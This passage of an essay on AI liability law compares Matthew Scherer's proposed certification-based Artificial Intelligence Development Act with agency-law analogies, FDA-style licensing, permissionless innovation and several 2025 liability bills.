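It is less clear whether the Act covers the free release itself. In one passage Scherer applied strict liability to uncertified programs "offered for commercial sale or use". A free download is not a sale, but it might count as an offer for commercial use if the licence allows businesses to use the model. A release licensed only for research probably would not. Elsewhere he wrote more broadly of companies that "develop, sell, or operate AI" without a certificate, which could include a company that gives its model away. If a hobbyist runs a downloaded model at home and it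 damages a stranger's computer, the hobbyist has neither sold anything nor used the model commercially, so under the narrower wording the victim could rely only on ordinary tort law.

Congress could solve this by treating any public release as an offer for use. But a volunteer who contributed a few lines to a free library might then have to pay for a disaster caused by someone else's product. Covering only companies that train large models would be fairer, since they can better afford certification and damages.

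Developers of open-weight models would also have little reason to apply for certification. A certificate protects a particular version, but people download these models partly because they can modify them, so the developer would get little lasting benefit from it.

### Scherer's later writing on responsibility

Scherer did not expect Congress to act soon. In *Digital Analogues (Intro)* (Scherer, June 2016), he predicted that courts would have to decide who pays, and would do so by comparing AI with things the law already covers. One comparison was with animals. If a farmer's pet wolf kills a neighbour's chickens, the farmer has to pay even if the wolf had always been tame. If a chihuahua kills them, the neighbour generally has to show that the owner knew that particular dog was dangerous. Scherer suggested that courts might treat risky systems such as autonomous weapons like wolves, and harmless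 systems or those with a good safety record like pet dogs.

This resembles the Act's two rules, except that a judge would sort the systems after an accident instead of the Agency doing so beforehand. Lior objected that the sorting would be arbitrary, because all AI systems are domesticated in the sense that people have trained them for some purpose, and even a system with an innocent purpose can behave unpredictably.

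Scherer also argued, in a 2018 *Nevada Law Journal* article called *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, that courts could treat an AI system as the agent of the people or companies that created or deployed it, much as an employee acts for an employer, even though the system is not a legal person. He noted, in a passage quoted in Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025), that agency law already allows for agents who use their own discretion and sometimes act against instructions. The company behind a system would therefore not escape responsibility just because the system behaved unexpectedly.

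He also thought this approach would protect designers and sellers when harm resulted from "transformations" of their technology and not from "mere implementations" of it. A judge would draw a similar distinction at the Act's pre-trial hearing, but this protection would not depend on a certificate. Under the Act, the designer of an uncertified system could have to pay in full even if a customer had transformed it. The 2018 approach would shift more of the responsibility from designers to the companies that adapt and use their systems.

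One legal obstacle is that computer programs cannot "at present" be agents under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law. Kolt also cites the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who points out that a person is not liable for what an agent does beyond its actual or apparent authority. A victim would therefore find it hardest to hold that person liable when a system did something far outside its task, which is also when its behaviour would be least foreseeable.

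Scherer also opposed a legal technique that could leave no person responsible. The law professor Shawn Bayern had argued that someone could set up a limited liability company, sign an agreement putting software in charge of it, and then leave, so that the company had no human members. Scherer replied that courts would not let the company continue once its only member had gone. Bayern (2019) answered in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* that the founder could instead set up two companies that own each other, and that the technique would need to work in only one state. Such a company could operate a dangerous system while holding very little money. If the system was uncertified, the Act would at least let the victim collect from the businesses that had developed or sold it.

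## How does the proposal compare with licensing and with later bills?

Scherer chose not to let the Agency ban AI systems because he thought that power would stifle innovation. He called his plan a middle course, but conceded that if AI poses a catastrophic risk, the law might need something like the Food and Drug Administration's drug approval process, with several phases of testing before any sale.

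Scherer meant the Act to start a conversation, and he listed alternatives that he considered at least as plausible. The government could pay for safety research, as the legal scholar John McGinnis had proposed, and tort law could penalise developers who ignored the results. The law could require companies to insure their AI systems with approved insurers, so that the market put a price on the risk. "AI sunshine laws" could make companies publish their code and specifications so that the public could find the dangers, as readers find errors in Wikipedia.

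Scherer's strangest alternative was legal personhood, under which an AI system could own assets and victims could sue it directly. Its owners would be protected from most lawsuits, but a court could "pierce the AI veil" and hold them liable if the system had too little money. He also suggested a minimum wage for AI systems, high enough to cover the harm they could be expected to do. The Regulatory Review's *Encouraging Efficient Errors in AI Technologies* (2020) later argued for a version in which each system would become a limited liability corporation. Whether this worked would depend on how much money the law made the owners put in, because a corporation with too little could not pay its victims.

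### The case for licensing

In *An FDA for Algorithms*, the lawyer Andrew Tutt (2017) argued for the stricter option, a federal agency that could keep dangerous algorithms off the market. He accepted that, for most products, lawsuits and damage to a company's reputation correct mistakes quickly enough. But he argued that the correction comes too late when an algorithm makes a grievous error only rarely or does harm that nobody can trace.

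His main evidence was the history of drug regulation. In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous antifreeze, without testing whether the mixture was toxic. Over a hundred people died, most of them children. Congress responded the next year by authorising the FDA to review new drugs before sale. Around 1960 the agency held up the sedative thalidomide for a year because the evidence for it looked weak, and during the delay doctors discovered that it caused severe birth defects.

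The 1937 case is a problem for Scherer's proposal because the threat of strict liability only works on a company that considers what its product might do, and this company had not checked. A licensing agency would at least have asked for the tests. The comparison with drugs is weaker for general-purpose AI, because a drug trial tests one substance for a stated use, while a general-purpose model has no single stated use.

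Tutt's plan was also milder than its title suggests. He sketched a scale of five types of algorithm, from "white box" programs that follow fixed instructions to systems that can improve themselves, and suggested that the agency could leave the vast majority of algorithms alone. Scherer's Act has no such scale, so it has to rely on its definition of AI alone to separate dangerous software from harmless software.

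Under one of Tutt's sample standards for approval before sale, a company would have to show, with 95% confidence, that its self-driving car was involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. Even with no fatal accidents, that would take about 265 million miles of driving (3 divided by 1.13, times 100 million). An agency that required this evidence before sale would have to allow enormous trials on public roads or accept simulations instead. Under the Act, the company could sell the car and gather the evidence as people drove it, but would be strictly liable for crashes in the meantime. The public would be part of the test in either case, but the Act would give injured people a claim against everyone in the chain.

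In a footnote, Tutt assumed that Congress, given its long practice in such matters, would not regulate algorithms through "a kind of federal tort regulatory system", which is the kind of law Scherer wanted. This was a prediction about Congress, not an objection to the idea. Congress has not created the agency Tutt proposed either.

Arbel, Tokson and Lin made a different argument for licensing, based on timing, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that officials should oversee a system's architecture, goals, training and testing as well as its release. They thought lawsuits useful but insufficient, because courts are overworked, enforcement is slow and penalties may be too small to deter anyone. They cited an OpenAI experiment in which a coding error reversed the sign of the reward, so training pushed the model towards the output people had rated worst. The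 researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

The result was a model that wrote sexually explicit text, which did no great damage. A similar mistake with a far more capable model could do harm before anyone offered it for sale. The Act is weak here because, under the narrower of Scherer's two wordings, a company could train a dangerous model for its own research without facing strict liability. A licensing system could cover the training itself.

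Arbel and colleagues based their case for precaution on the maximin rule, under which a decision-maker chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule doesn't depend on how likely the outcomes are, so it suits cases in which nobody can estimate the probabilities. If the worst outcome of light regulation is human extinction and the worst outcome of licensing is a long delay to useful technology, maximin favours licensing.

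One objection is that the rule would sacrifice any benefit, however large and likely, to avoid a remote disaster. The three scholars replied that regulation need not mean a complete ban, that officials could relax it if people needed AI to meet some other threat, and that later generations could still choose to speed up. These are good replies, but the argument assumes that licensing would improve the worst case. It might not if the agency approved a dangerous system by mistake, or if the work moved to a country with no such agency. Scherer's concession about catastrophic risk lends their argument some support, though he left open whether the risk was real.

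In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill that combines licensing with strict liability, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. The blogger thezvi (2024) went through it clause by clause in *RTFB*. Under the bill, a new federal administration would sort systems into tiers of concern, at first partly by the amount of computing used to train them. Developers of "high-concern" systems would need separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the model's weights and deployment. Training a system after the administration had refused a permit would be a felony.

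The bill would also make developers strictly, jointly and severally liable, with an exception for bona fide errors. They could not argue in their defense that the system's misalignment was unforeseeable. A permit apparently would not exempt them from this liability. Scherer used liability as the penalty for going without approval, whereas the Center wanted developers both to have approval and to pay for the harm.

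thezvi supported much of the bill but worried about how officials would use their discretion. They would score each application, and the score would take in the applicant's reputation as well as its safety plans, which could favour insiders. Models with openly published weights would do badly on five of the eight considerations for deployment, since their developers cannot control what users do with them.

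The Agency's lack of power is an advantage when it wrongly refuses an application, because the company can still sell its product and carry the greater liability. Under licensing, the company could not sell it at all. This difference matters more now that a president can probably fire the leaders of such an agency at will, because a president who wanted to punish a company could do less damage by having it denied a certificate than by having it denied a license. But the same lack of power means that the Agency could not keep a system it knew to be dangerous off the market.

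### The case for doing less

Other writers think even the Act would go too far. Thierer, Castillo O’Sullivan and Russell (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, defended "permissionless innovation", the view that people should be free to develop a new technology unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm, and that any other problems can be addressed when they appear. The Act would let companies innovate without permission, but it would partly reverse this presumption, because they would face the harsher liability rule before anyone had shown their systems to be dangerous.

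Dickinson (2026) gives the fullest recent defence of existing law in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that general rules about negligence, defective products and fraud already cover AI. His clearest example is defamation. ChatGPT falsely stated that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery. Defamation law can apply to such a statement even though no human wrote it, because the law has never required the defendant to have written the words. A company can be liable for careless design, or for continuing to publish a statement after learning that it is false.

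Dickinson admitted that some accidents are harder, such as when a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that does not exist and hits another vehicle, and nobody can tell whether the code, the training data or an interaction between the car's systems was responsible. He offered courts several options. They could leave the law alone, so that a victim who cannot prove a wrong recovers nothing and relies on insurance, or they could apply true strict liability. They could also use *res ipsa loquitur*, a doctrine under which a court presumes carelessness when that kind of accident ordinarily happens only through negligence. The defendant then has to show that it took care. The doctrine proved useful in the lawsuits over Toyota cars that suddenly accelerated in the 2010s.

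This is a serious answer to Scherer's fear that victims would be unable to prove negligence, but it works best for familiar accidents. A judge knows that cars do not ordinarily accelerate by themselves unless someone has been careless, but nobody knows what ordinarily causes a new kind of AI failure. The options also lead to opposite results, and courts in different states could choose different ones, whereas under the Act a company would know on the day of sale which rule applied. The common law can also do little about harm too large for any defendant to pay for.

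Scherer could still borrow from Dickinson. The Act requires the victim of a certified system to prove "actual negligence", and it is unclear whether a court could presume negligence under *res ipsa loquitur*. If it could, certification would leave victims much better off.

Dickinson also argues that regulators cannot gather all the scattered and changing information they would need, that established companies capture the regulatory process, and that procedure makes outdated rules hard to replace. One of his examples is a 1901 Minnesota law that required lift operators in larger cities to hold a licence. By the following year, a union with 90% of one city's operators planned to shut out anyone without a licence.

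These general arguments against regulation apply to the Act to different degrees. Scattered information is less of a problem than under licensing, because a company that knows its system is safe can skip certification and risk paying damages if it is wrong. Regulatory capture could be as bad as under licensing, because a large company with a certificate would gain from demanding standards that its smaller rivals could not afford to meet, leaving them with the heavier liability. Outdated rules would also be a danger, especially an outdated definition of AI.

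In *Nudging Robots*, Guihot, Matthew and Suzor (2017) thought governments had lost much of their ability to regulate AI as their own resources shrank and technology companies grew more powerful. They suggested that regulators start by signaling what they expect of developers, then work with the industry to learn where the worst risks are, and regulate those first. The lack of resources and power would be a problem for any new agency, but Scherer's would also need expert examiners from its first day, before it had the knowledge this gradual approach is meant to build.

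Danaher's two main doubts about the Act would also apply to licensing. A licensing agency would have to judge the same unpredictable systems and find the same hidden developers, although it could refuse approval when it was unsure.

### Bills that trade safety measures for legal protection

Since 2025, American legislators have proposed several bills that share some features with Scherer's proposed Act. Their sponsors did not necessarily take these features from him, because the idea of giving sellers of certified products some legal protection is older than his article. Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, for example, the Department of Homeland Security can certify anti-terrorism products, which gives their sellers a defence in court.

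California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have handed certification to private organisations chosen by the state's attorney general. A developer could have cited its certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill did not pass the state Senate that year.

The policy writer Dean Ball argued for a similar system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers could choose to submit to a government-authorised private body in return for protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Ball had argued earlier, in *How Should AI Liability Work* in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that innovative technologies very often have limited exposure to tort claims, citing COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches and social media. These examples show that innovation and legal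 protection often go together, but not that the protection caused the innovation. Social media also weakens the case for protection, since many people think its companies would have built safer products if they had more to fear from lawsuits.

Two federal bills from 2025 include no certifier. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from lawsuits over errors their systems make when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use them to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish documents describing how the model works, what it is designed to do and where it fails. The developer would lose the protection for reckless or wilful misconduct. The bill resembles Scherer's "sunshine laws" and would reward disclosure with legal protection.

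The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, takes the opposite approach. It would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court for defective design, inadequate warnings and similar failings. This would settle whether AI is a product or a service, a question Scherer expected courts to struggle with for years. Congress passed neither bill in 2025.

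| Proposal | Who certifies | What approval earns | Without approval | New claim for victims? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scherer's Act | A federal agency | Victims must prove negligence | Strict, joint and several liability | Yes, if the system is uncertified |
| Center for AI Policy bill | A federal agency, through permits | Permission to proceed | High-concern systems are illegal | Yes |
| SB 813 | Private bodies | A defence in injury and property cases | Existing law | No |
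| RISE Act | Nobody; the developer discloses | Protection when professionals use the system | Existing law | No |
| AI LEAD Act | Nobody | Not applicable | Product liability for all | Yes |

Scherer's Act would first make the law harsher for companies, then let them return to a negligence standard by getting their systems certified. SB 813 and the RISE Act would start from existing law and reduce companies' liability, so they could only leave a victim worse off, unless the certification or disclosure prevented the injury.

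The same difference affects how much a company would pay for a certificate. In the earlier invented example, a system had a 1% yearly chance of doing $100 million of harm, and a certificate under Scherer's Act was worth $0.8 million a year. If existing law requires victims to prove negligence, and they can do so in one case in five, the company's expected cost without a certificate is only $0.2 million a year, so even a certificate that defeated every claim could not be worth more than that. If certification costs $0.5 million a year, the company would apply under Scherer's Act but not under a bill like SB 813. A private certifier could attract the company by charging less, most easily by checking systems less thoroughly.

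Critics of private certification worry that developers would choose their certifier and pay its fees, so a strict certifier could lose customers to a lenient one. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage securities and many of the top ratings turned out to be worthless. Ball answers that the government could withdraw a careless certifier's authority, and every developer it had approved would then lose its legal protection. A careful developer would therefore have a reason to avoid a lax certifier. The threat is less convincing if one certifier approves several of the largest AI companies, because officials might hesitate to expose them all to lawsuits at once.

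Scherer's single public Agency would have no competitors to undercut it, though it could still become too friendly with the companies it examined. Private bodies might hire experts more easily, since they would not be tied to government salaries. A legislature could combine the two by letting private bodies test systems while a public agency set the standards and repeated a sample of the tests.

The AI LEAD Act would create a new federal claim, which SB 813 does not, and this would give companies more reason to want a certificate. Together, the two bills would come fairly close to Scherer's plan, with private certifiers in place of the Agency. But a state cannot create a defence to a federal claim, so Congress would have to write the certificate into the federal law.
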